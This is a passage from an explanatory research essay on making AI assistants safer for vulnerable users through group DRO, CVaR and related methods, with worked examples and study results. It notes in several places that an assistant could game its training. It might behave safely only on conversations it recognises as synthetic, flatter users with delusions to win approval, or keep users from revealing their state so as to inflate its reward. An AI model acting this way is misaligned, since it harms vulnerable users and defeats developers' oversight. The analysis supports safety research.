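Having clinicians review real conversations makes the consent problem worse, because a stranger then reads about the user's crisis. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but the text can still contain details that identify someone. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors reviewing Meta's AI chats said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

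Developers can train on synthetic conversations instead of real ones. This is the most natural choice for children, who can't agree to the use of their real conversations. Meta already uses synthetic data to make its AI safer and to fill gaps where it lacks real examples. But synthetic conversations can be unrealistic. A clinician may write a short exchange in which the danger is plain, whereas a real delusion can build over thousands of messages. If the assistant can tell synthetic conversations from real ones, it can learn to respond safely to the synthetic ones while still responding to the real ones in whatever way earns high ratings. Synthetic data therefore works best when developers also exclude the real conversations it replaces. To check realism, a developer could train a classifier to separate synthetic conversations from real ones, then rewrite the synthetic ones until the classifier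 does little better than chance.

If a developer uses real conversations only for testing, it keeps the evidence of failures without directly rewarding any response. But a developer that tries 50 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best score has in effect trained on the test, if only weakly. Anthropic's policy allows it to train safety models on conversations flagged for review, even if the user hasn't agreed to help improve Claude. Using a crisis conversation this way could improve a detector without teaching the assistant to seek the user's approval.

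To compare these options fairly, a developer could train a copy of the same starting model under each one, then have clinicians judge how each version responds to real crisis conversations left out of all the training data. The developer would also need to test ordinary conversations about grief and conflict, where exclusion might make the responses worse.

Such a test needs real conversations that people have agreed to share. A developer could ask for permission some weeks after a crisis, when the person is better able to decide. But the people who agreed wouldn't be typical. Those who had recovered would be easier to reach than those who hadn't, and someone who still believed what the assistant had confirmed might donate the conversation to show how much it had helped.

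## The case for training on behalf of the worst-off group

Removing crisis conversations keeps misleading approval out of training, but it doesn't teach an assistant how to respond in a crisis. A developer could instead give the most influence over training to the people the assistant currently serves worst. Supporters would judge an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people by how it treats this group, because a good average doesn't show how the assistant will treat someone in danger. Many people at risk already rely on assistants. According to surveys cited in *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), around half of the language model users who report an ongoing mental health condition turn to the models for help.

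Whether the worst-off deserve priority is partly a moral question, but there is also a practical argument. Separate safeguards can weaken unintentionally, as when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than an earlier model on OpenAI's self-harm test. Training that keeps checking each group's results and shifts effort to the group doing worst could correct such a decline before release.

### What the objective changes

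Suppose a developer has sorted its training conversations into groups, such as everyday requests, grief and conflict, and crisis. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $g$, where loss is a score that rises as responses get worse and $\theta$ stands for the assistant's adjustable parameters. If $p_g$ is the group's share of conversations, ordinary training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

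The worst-group objective replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Consider the earlier example of a change that helps 998,000 users a little and harms 2,000 badly. Ordinary training adopts the change because it raises the average. If the two groups started at the same level, training with the worst-group objective rejects it, and would do so even if the 2,000 users lost only one point each.

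The choice of objective matters most when an assistant has to treat two groups alike. If it can tell them apart and the score is right, ordinary training can already teach it a safe response for each group.

The maximum can also be written as a search over mixtures of the groups:

$$\max_g L_g(\theta) = \max_q \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ can't be negative and add up to 1. The least favorable mixture contains only the worst group. This makes the objective a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the least favorable mixture of data within a stated set, in place of the mixture observed. The version with named groups, group DRO, needs a group label for every training example, although other methods try to do without labels. The finished model doesn't need to be told which group a user belongs to.

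### How training shifts toward the worst group

The obvious method is to find the worst group at each step and train only on that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually:

1. Give every group an equal weight.
2. Measure each group's loss, and multiply its weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast weights change.
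3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, then return to step 2.

The algorithm estimates these losses from a few examples at a time. For the same number of passes through the data, it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Here are two rounds with invented losses and $\eta = 1$:

| | Everyday requests | Grief and conflict | Crisis |
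|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 97% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Starting weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight × $e^{\text{loss}}$ | 0.407 | 0.550 | 0.906 |
| New weight | 21.9% | 29.5% | 48.6% |
| Loss in round 2, after one update | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight × $e^{\text{loss}}$ | 0.295 | 0.486 | 0.886 |
| New weight | 17.7% | 29.2% | 53.1% |
| Loss after the second update | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

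In round 2, the crisis group's loss has fallen but is still the highest, so its weight keeps rising. By the end, the worst group's loss has dropped from 1.0 to 0.45. But the average loss per conversation has risen from 0.21 to 0.35, because everyday requests make up nearly all conversations and the assistant now handles them slightly worse. Ordinary training would not have made either update.

### What the method has achieved

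Sagawa's team tested group DRO on tasks where a shortcut usually works. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that usually showed waterbirds against water. A model that relied on the background did well on average but failed on waterbirds photographed on land. The other tasks were recognizing hair color, where the smallest group was blond men, and deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" are a useful but unreliable clue.

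| Task | Smallest group in training data | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 91.4% | −3.5 points |
| Hair color | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 88.9% | −2.0 points |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 77.7% | −1.4 points |

The team also tested giving every group a fixed, equal weight. This method came close to group DRO on the two image tasks, but on sentence pairs it scored 64.8% for the worst group, slightly below ordinary training. Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, so a developer can't always choose the right weights in advance.

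Group DRO is no longer the strongest method for problems like these. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually beat a method that retrains only a model's last layer, but took longer to train and generally produced smaller gains than two newer correction methods.

#### From right answers to preferences

Each photograph in these tests had a correct label. In 2024, two teams applied the same idea to preferences, where groups can disagree without either being wrong.

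In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Their algorithm gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. They tested it on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected.

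Two countries started with the lowest accuracy, and the algorithm gave them more weight. The worst-served country ended up with a lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary preference training, though the size of the gain appears only in charts. Each prompt named the country, so the model didn't have to infer whose opinion it was predicting, but an assistant would have to infer a user's delusion from the conversation.

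In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sorted annotators into clusters by their preferences, so they didn't need group labels. They trained a reward model for each cluster, then at each step trained the assistant for whichever cluster's reward was lowest. The main experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and annotators simulated by GPT-4 with two opposing sets of preferences. After four rounds of sorting, every simulated annotator was in the right cluster.

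A single reward model correctly predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, when the majority was ten times as large. On one pair of preferences, an assistant trained on that unbalanced data beat the original Tulu2 in 45.1% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 60.0% and also raised the majority's figure slightly, from 55.1% to 57.5%.

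Part of that gain came from balancing the data. MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, and a single reward model trained on equal groups reached 52.0%. Across three pairs of preferences, MaxMin-RLHF beat this fairer baseline by 2 to 8 points for the group that would have been the minority. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

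#### Newer methods

Later work has used other kinds of groups and gentler ways of shifting weight. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) grouped survey answers by country or demographic group and tracked how well the model matched each one. Giving more weight to groups the model had matched poorly raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) compared each reward with past rewards from people with similar preferences, so that common preferences wouldn't outweigh rare ones.

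In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent applied this approach to groups of mathematics problems rather than people. They sorted the problems by how often the model solved them and gave more weight to the harder ones. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was about 10% higher than with ordinary training. This shows that the approach can work in reinforcement learning on language models, at least when a computer can check the answers.

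None of these methods appears to use psychological vulnerability to define a group. Researchers have used it in testing. *SimAI* (2026), for example, simulates vulnerable users to find out how assistants treat them over long conversations. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) has the closest training method. It cites teenage suicides and delusional spirals as motivation, but its method targets the worst outcomes regardless of which users have them.

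### Why the signal matters more than the weights

The main objection is that this kind of training improves the worst group's score on whatever signal the developer supplies. The algorithm would treat the losses in the worked example the same way whether they were clinicians' ratings of harm or users' disapproval.

Suppose the losses measure users' disapproval, and the crisis group consists of people with delusions, which the assistant gently questions. These users dislike being questioned, so they have the highest loss. The algorithm gives them 53% of the weight, and the assistant can reduce their loss by agreeing with them. A developer who set out to protect these users would have trained the assistant to confirm their delusions.

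The result could be worse than ordinary training on approval, because these users would no longer be rare in training. If the assistant can recognize them, raising their weight from 0.2% to 53% makes the training pressure to agree with them more than 250 times as strong. If it can't, their approval of flattery would outweigh equally strong disapproval from everyone else, and the assistant would flatter all its users more and more until the others' disapproval grew strong enough to balance that approval.

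If the assistant already confirms their delusions, these users are satisfied and have a low loss, so the algorithm shifts weight away from them.

None of the experiments above tested this, so the argument rests on how the algorithm works and on evidence about approval. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) argues that people judging responses tend to prefer those that agree with them, and that this becomes dangerous when a user has psychosis. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to exploit 2% of users even though their ratings carried no extra weight, and the effect showed little sign of fading when that share was smaller.

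A group's own preferences are a suitable target for survey opinions, because a model meant to represent opinion in Nigeria should match what Nigerians say. They are much less suitable when the preference is part of a user's illness, so for vulnerable users the method needs either an expert's judgment of each response or a measure of what happened to the user afterward.

#### What could replace approval

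A general safety score may not be enough. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that therapy often requires people to stay with distressing material and challenge their own thinking, while models trained to be safe and helpful tend to protect them from distress. Training an assistant harder on such a score might make it better at soothing people and worse at helping them recover. Using judgments from clinicians who know the condition would avoid some of this problem, but those judgments are expensive and, as OpenAI found, not always consistent.

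A language model could score many more conversations if it had a profile of each user, as the judge did in Kempermann and colleagues' tests. These scores don't depend on whether the user liked the response, but a developer would need to check them against clinicians' judgments before giving them more than half the weight in training.

Outcome measures, such as follow-up interviews, could catch the subtler, long-term harms that *Alignment Plausibility* argues current safeguards miss. But a user who still holds a false belief may report that everything is fine, so the developer might need information from a clinician as well.

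Using a separate signal for one group also makes the groups harder to compare. If clinicians rate the crisis group's conversations while other users rate their own with a thumbs-up, strict clinicians could make the crisis group look worst even if the assistant treats it well. The developer could find out which group is doing worst by having the same experts rate a sample of conversations from every group.

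One label for all vulnerable users would also hide differences between them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* found that the pattern of risk depended on the simulated user's condition and on what they wanted from the conversation. A chatbot may reinforce unusual beliefs in users with psychosis, while users with insecure attachment may grow dependent on it. An average over both groups could improve while one got worse, so training should probably treat them separately, even though that leaves fewer examples in each group.

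### Small groups and hard groups

A large model can memorize a small group's examples without learning to treat new members of that group well. In the first hair-color tests by Sagawa and colleagues, the models trained the ordinary way and with group DRO both classified nearly every training photograph correctly, but each scored only 41.1% on the worst group in new photographs. Once a model makes almost no mistakes in training, group DRO has no failing group to prioritize.

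The team solved much of this problem by stopping training early or adding a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly. With the penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. The team also added a margin of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by testing. A group of 2,000 conversations would get a margin about 22 times as large as that of a group of 998,000. On the bird task, the margin raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

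These remedies may work less well for conversations, which vary more than photographs of birds. An assistant could still learn to repeat a few clinician-approved phrases to everyone who mentions suicide. The developer would need varied examples and a separate set of test conversations for each group.

The opposite problem arises when a group's loss stays high whatever the assistant does. If losses in the worked example stayed at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the crisis group would hold about 95% of the weight after ten rounds. Everyone else would lose influence over training with no benefit to people in crisis.

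One answer is to mix the two objectives. Ramesh and colleagues propose giving each group the weight

$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\,q_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight, $q_g$ is the weight that moves toward the worst group, and $\chi$ is between 0 and 1. With three groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, no group ever falls below one-sixth of the total. They leave open how to choose $\chi$. Srewa and colleagues also let every group keep some weight, and in most of their tests this gave better overall results than training only for the worst group.

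A developer could also estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group and subtract it from the group's actual loss, so that training gives more weight to groups with room to improve. But if the developer underestimates how much an assistant can help people with long-standing delusions, it will give up on them too early.

A high loss can also come from bad labels. *DORO* (2021) therefore ignores a chosen fraction of the training examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that many are errors. In crisis conversations, some of these examples will be those where the assistant did the most harm, so a clinician should review them before the developer discards them.

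## Protecting the worst-off when nobody knows who they are

Group DRO needs a group label for every training conversation, but vulnerable users' conversations rarely have one. Someone who wants help with a cover letter has no reason to mention that they stopped taking their medication last week. Someone in a first manic episode may not realize anything is wrong.

A company could ask users whether they are vulnerable, but many would object, and the law can restrict such questions. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) points out that lenders in the United States may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. EU law is even stricter about health data. Even an accurate label can go out of date within weeks, or partway through a conversation.

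A latent group is one that differs in risk but isn't labeled in the data. Most methods for protecting latent groups come from research on classifiers, so they need some adaptation for assistants.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Duchi and colleagues choose a minimum share α and try to serve every group at least that large, whoever is in it. Ten people can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, but only the worst-off group of the minimum size matters.

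Suppose ten users have average losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and α is 20%. The worst-served pair has losses of 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.8. Every other pair has a lower average, and adding a third person lowers the average to at most 0.67. So the worst-served group of at least 20% is the worst-served 20% of users. If training lowers the average loss of the worst-served 20% to 0.5, no group of two or more can average above 0.5, including groups the developer never thought of, such as night-shift workers or the recently bereaved.

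The average among the worst fraction α is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For $N$ users with losses $\ell_i$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big\}.$$

In the example, $\eta = 0.4$ gives $0.4 + (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.8$. This form is convenient because training can adjust the threshold $\eta$ along with the model.

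The guarantee weakens quickly for groups smaller than α. If vulnerable users are 0.2% of the total and α is 1%, their average loss could be up to five times the CVaR, because the worst 1% also includes better-served people who lower its average loss. Setting α to 0.2% removes this discrepancy, but then only two users in every thousand affect training.

With so few users, chance is a serious problem. Suppose every user has a one-in-five chance of a bad response, with a loss of 1, and otherwise gets a good one, with a loss of 0. In a typical sample of ten, two people have a loss of 1 and look like a badly served group, even though everyone had the same risk.

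Duchi and colleagues therefore target expected loss, the average that people like this user would suffer, rather than the loss one person happened to suffer. With only one observation per person, they assume that similar people have similar expected losses. In tests on word similarity, wine quality and predictions of reoffending, their method did well on groups missing from its training data. A developer of assistants can also sample several responses to the same conversation and average their scores.

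### When badly served users leave

Latent groups can also shrink. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from its remaining users. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k,$$

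where $R_k$ is the group's average loss under the current model $\theta^{(t)}$, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The group's share of the next training set is its $\lambda_k$ divided by the total. If the model serves a group badly, more of its members leave, the next model gives the group less weight, and the service gets worse again.

In one simulation, two groups started out equal in size and almost equally well served. Random fluctuations then favored one group, and after 500 rounds of ordinary training the other had nearly vanished from the data.

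The team's remedy is a form of DRO that ignores losses below a threshold $\eta$ and squares the excess above it:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\Big\{\eta + C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(\theta)-\eta,\,0)^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

The constant $C$ grows as the smallest group to be protected shrinks. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the worst group's loss stays low enough in every round, its share of users never falls below the chosen minimum. In the simulation, the remedy held accuracy steady at about 80%.

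They also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 online workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, and used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, the minority dialect, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Scores for Standard American English fell slightly.

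The argument assumes that people leave when a product serves them badly, but some vulnerable users may be more likely to stay. Suppose an assistant gains 1,000 users a month, two of them prone to delusions, and loses 10% of its other users each month. The table shows the delusion-prone group's long-run share of users.

| What the assistant does | Monthly departures among delusion-prone users | Their eventual share of users |
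|---|---|---|
| Treats them no better or worse than others | 10% | 0.2% |
| Upsets them | 50% | 0.04% |
| Confirms their delusions | 1% | 2% |

In the last row, the number of harmed users grows, and so does the number of approving ratings they give. A developer watching for shrinking groups would miss these users. Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones known to suffer.

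### Training twice

A simpler method uses a model's mistakes to find the people it serves badly. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early, before it has memorized the hard examples.
2. Collect the training examples that it still gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, with each of those examples repeated many times.

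A developer would need clinicians or a tested automated judge to decide which of an assistant's responses count as mistakes, because the responses aren't simply right or wrong.

Liu's team compared this with CVaR training and with group DRO, which, unlike the other methods, used group labels. They tested the methods on Sagawa and colleagues' tasks, which involved classifying birds, hair color and sentence pairs, and on a fourth task involving toxic comments.

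| Worst-group accuracy | Birds | Hair color | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on average, but lowered average accuracy by about four points. CVaR, which has the better guarantee, did much worse. It reselects the highest-loss examples at each step, and on the bird task the selection kept changing, at times covering as little as a fifth of the worst group. Just Train Twice also did worse when it updated its list of mistakes more often.

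Most of the repeated examples come from outside the worst group. On the bird task, the list of mistakes included 87.5% of that group, but other birds made up about four-fifths of the list. The worst group was about 16 times as common on the list as in the full data. If an assistant's developer achieved the same concentration for a group that made up 0.2% of the full data, that group would still make up only about 3% of the repeated conversations.

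#### Labels for tuning

Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training, but Liu's team used a small set of examples with group labels to choose settings such as when to stop training and how many times to repeat the examples the first model got wrong. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on classifying birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on classifying hair color. Worst-group accuracy for CVaR also fell sharply without the group labels.

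The labeled set can be small, and 119 photographs were enough on the bird task. But if only 0.2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a clinician would have to read about 50,000 random ones to find 100. A developer could use a classifier to pick likely cases, but would then be tuning the assistant for the vulnerable users who are easiest for the classifier to spot.

### Searching for the group

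Another approach is to infer the groups first and then protect them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) sorts examples into clusters and runs group DRO on the clusters as if they were labeled groups. Each cluster that matched a badly served group contained most of that group's members, but often many other examples too. Some clusters were meaningful groups that human annotators hadn't labeled.

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues train a second model, the adversary, to find where the first one fails. The adversary takes each example's features and correct label as input, but not the first model's loss, and gives the example a weight. It learns to give high weights where losses are high, while the first model learns to reduce the weighted loss. Because the adversary can use only patterns in the features and labels,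 it tends not to give extra weight to errors scattered at random.

The team scored each model by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For income prediction, the score for the smallest group rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Unlike Liu's team, this team chose its settings without any group labels.

On data about reoffending, however, the worst group's score fell from 0.674 to 0.658. A simple model could infer race correctly 90% of the time from the income data but only 61% of the time from the reoffending data, so the adversary had less information about group membership. The reoffending data also had unreliable labels.

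For an assistant, the adversary could be a language model that reads conversations and predicts which ones went badly. Its predictions might show that responses are worst in late-night conversations where users have stopped mentioning other people. The model couldn't help someone whose messages look like everyone else's.

### What a bad score can mean

All these methods treat a high loss as a sign that someone needs help, but it can also come from a careless rating, a joke that the judge took literally, or a user who marks good responses as bad for fun. *DORO* shows that DRO is sensitive to such errors. On a set of 5,049 records about reoffending, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and very unstable. It became accurate and stable after the researchers removed 1,000 of the hardest examples. When they then reversed 20% of the labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO got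 much worse. But for an assistant, discarding the 1% of conversations with the highest loss could remove every one with a group that accounts for 0.2% of all conversations.

An adversary may not detect scattered mistakes, but pranks and organized attacks have patterns. If hundreds of people give a thumbs down whenever the assistant mentions a particular politician, the adversary can find that pattern more easily than it can find a few scattered people in crisis.

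Judgments of harm can be unreliable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, when each prompt had few raters, excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters tended to see more harm. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen out unreliable raters in advance.

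When loss is measured by approval, these methods miss users with delusions who are satisfied with the assistant, as group DRO does. In the example with ten users, suppose the person with a loss of 0.9 is such a user, and that 0.9 is a clinician's judgment. Measured by approval, this person's loss is 0. The worst 20% are then the people with losses of 0.7 and 0.4, and the person in most danger gets no weight. Just Train Twice would leave this user off the list of mistakes, and an adversary searching for high losses would not single them out. Methods that work without group labels therefore depend even more on the score than group DRO does, because they use it to decide who is in the group as well as to measure how well the assistant serves them.

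### Hidden types in preference data

More recent methods infer hidden types of user from the comparisons used to train assistants. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating each person's type and refitting each type's reward model.

Clustering people by their choices works well when the types differ sharply. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 played two kinds of annotator, elementary school students and PhD students. Clustering their choices produced one group that was 95.6% PhD students and another that was 93.1% elementary school students. But clusters reflect the largest differences in preference. In a real product, those may be differences over length, tone or reading level, so people in crisis could be spread across every cluster.

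A small group is hard to serve even after the developer has identified it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is also a minority, because the group's separate reward model has little data. Their method, which learns what the groups have in common as well as how they differ, raised win rates by up to 20%.

#### What comparisons can't reveal

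Some information is missing from the data, and no method can recover it. Suppose half of all users choose response A and half choose B. Everyone might be indifferent and pick at random, or half might strongly want A and half strongly want B. With one anonymous choice per person, both situations produce the same data. Having the same people choose again can distinguish them, because those with strong preferences will repeat their choice and those who are indifferent will often switch.

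*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward across hidden user types. It also shows that pairing each comparison with another from the same user allows a partial correction. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues for asking people to rank three responses, because choices between two aren't enough to recover the types.

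Shirali and colleagues also raise a problem with using comparisons alone to help the worst-off type. Comparisons show which response each person prefers, but not who is worse off. Suppose type 1 values response A at 3 and B at 1, while type 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. The worst-off type gets 0 from A and 1 from B, so B is the better choice. Now add 5 to both of type 2's values. Nobody's comparisons change, because they depend only on the difference between each type's two values, but the worst-off type now gets 3 from A and 1 from B, so A is better.

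One way around this is to measure each type's regret, or how far a response falls short of that type's own best option. Adding 5 to both values leaves regret unchanged. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how Chidambaram and colleagues infer the types and then minimize the largest regret among them. But for users with delusions, regret has the same flaw as approval, so the developer would still need clinicians' judgments.

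#### When types are visible

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for assistants that see clues to a user's type and can respond to each type differently. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. With their method, the worst-served group's average rating was about 7% below the best that a fixed mix of coffees could achieve for that group, compared with about 22% below with a standard method that ignored groups. The ratios of best to achieved rating were 1.08 and 1.28, respectively.

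The method requires data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. The researchers prove that if the visible clues are unrelated to what users want, the worst-case guarantee can't improve on that of a method that ignores groups. Small groups also require a lot of data. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 0.2% of the population as for the whole population, the developer would need about 500 times as many users.

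### Moments instead of people

Sorting people into fixed types suits lasting differences better than passing crises, because someone who was well on Monday and suicidal on Thursday doesn't fit a single type. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), for instance, explicitly assumes that a user's preferences stay the same while the system is in use.

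A developer can instead define the group as a set of moments, which makes it smaller. If 2% of users have a two-week crisis at some point in a year, and use the assistant no more than usual during it, only about 0.08% of conversations happen during a crisis. A minimum share of 2% would then be far too large.

Nobody can observe directly whether a given moment belongs to the group, but each message gives some evidence. Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that the user is in danger after message $t$. Before the next message, the estimate allows for change:

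$$\bar p_{t+1} = s\,p_t + e\,(1-p_t),$$

where $s$ is the chance that existing danger continues and $e$ is the chance that new danger begins. The message then changes the odds:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \Lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\bar p_{t+1}}{1-\bar p_{t+1}}.$$

Here $\Lambda_{t+1}$ is how many times likelier the message is from someone in danger than from someone who isn't. In this invented example, danger continues from one message to the next 98% of the time and begins 0.1% of the time:

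| What the user mentions | Times likelier if in danger | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a job last week | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Not sleeping, and not having told anyone | 8 | 2% | 14% |
| Giving away belongings | 20 | 14% | 76% |

Suppose the third message had instead said that the user's sister was staying over and had booked a doctor's appointment. If someone in danger were a fifth as likely as other users to send that message, the estimate would have fallen to about 3%. This calculation treats each message as independent evidence. But lost jobs and lost sleep often go together, so a real system would have to avoid counting the same trouble twice.

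During training, the developer can weight the loss $\ell_t$ of each response by the estimate at that moment:

$$L_v = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

If the three responses had losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, their plain average would be 0.43, but the weighted loss would be 0.79, because the worst response came when the user was most likely to be in danger. No one has to label the user, and the developer can discard the estimates after training.

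During training, the developer can also use later messages to find out which replies to an ordinary remark about losing a job turn out badly, even though the assistant couldn't have recognized the danger when it replied. Once the third message is known, the chance that the user was already in danger at the first rises from 2% to 72%.

Several 2026 papers model users in a similar way, though for other purposes. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats what the user wants as a hidden state that can change with every turn. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) has a language model update its estimates about the user from message to message, including how ready they are to change a habit. It also models how the assistant's replies affect the user's state. That matters for delusions and dependence, because an assistant can make someone vulnerable who wasn't vulnerable at the start. Unlike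 a fixed group label, this kind of model could trace that change to particular replies.

If the reward depends on an estimate of the user's state, however, the assistant may learn to influence that estimate, just as it could learn to evade a filter on its training data. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), which trains assistants for tasks such as persuasion and emotional support, takes a partial precaution. The model that estimates the user's state for the reward stays frozen during training, and the assistant relies on a separate estimate based on less information. The assistant therefore has to work out the user's state for itself, but it could still increase its reward by keeping users from revealing that state.

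A developer would also need realistic estimates of how often danger begins, how long it lasts and which messages signal it. Making those estimates takes at least some conversations in which a clinician has marked when the danger started and ended, so even this approach needs some labels.

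## The case for training against the worst conversations

Methods for protecting unlabeled people still start by inferring something about users, such as which hidden group they belong to or how likely they are to be in danger. A developer could instead score every conversation, regardless of who had it, and train the assistant mainly on the lowest-scoring ones.

Supporters argue that training against the worst conversations can address harms that nobody foresaw, while separate safeguards cover only the harms on a list. An unforeseen harm would rank among the worst conversations as soon as the score reflected it. Once the assistant handled suicidal users well, their conversations would leave the bottom of the ranking and others would take their place. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* argues that developers should train directly on the tail of worst conversations instead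 of fixing failures one at a time. On this view, preference data already contain evidence that some users need something unusual, but averaging discards it before the model can learn from it.

As with group DRO, this works only if the score measures harm and not just approval.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Suppose a developer scores 20 conversations from 0 to 10 for how well they served the user, and sorts them:

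1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10

The average score is 6.9. If the risk level α is 20%, the developer looks at the worst four conversations. The value-at-risk is the lowest score that at least a fraction α of conversations fall at or below. Here it is 5, the highest score among the four. The CVaR is the average of the four scores, (1 + 2 + 4 + 5)/4 = 3.

Value-at-risk does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the scale extended below zero and the worst conversation scored −100 instead of 1, the value-at-risk would still be 5, but the CVaR would drop to about −22. CVaR is therefore more useful for harms that are rare but severe.

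The CVaR depends heavily on α. In this list it is 1 at α = 5%, 5.2 at 50%, and 6.9 at 100%, where it equals the average.

For a score $Z$ where higher is better, CVaR can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

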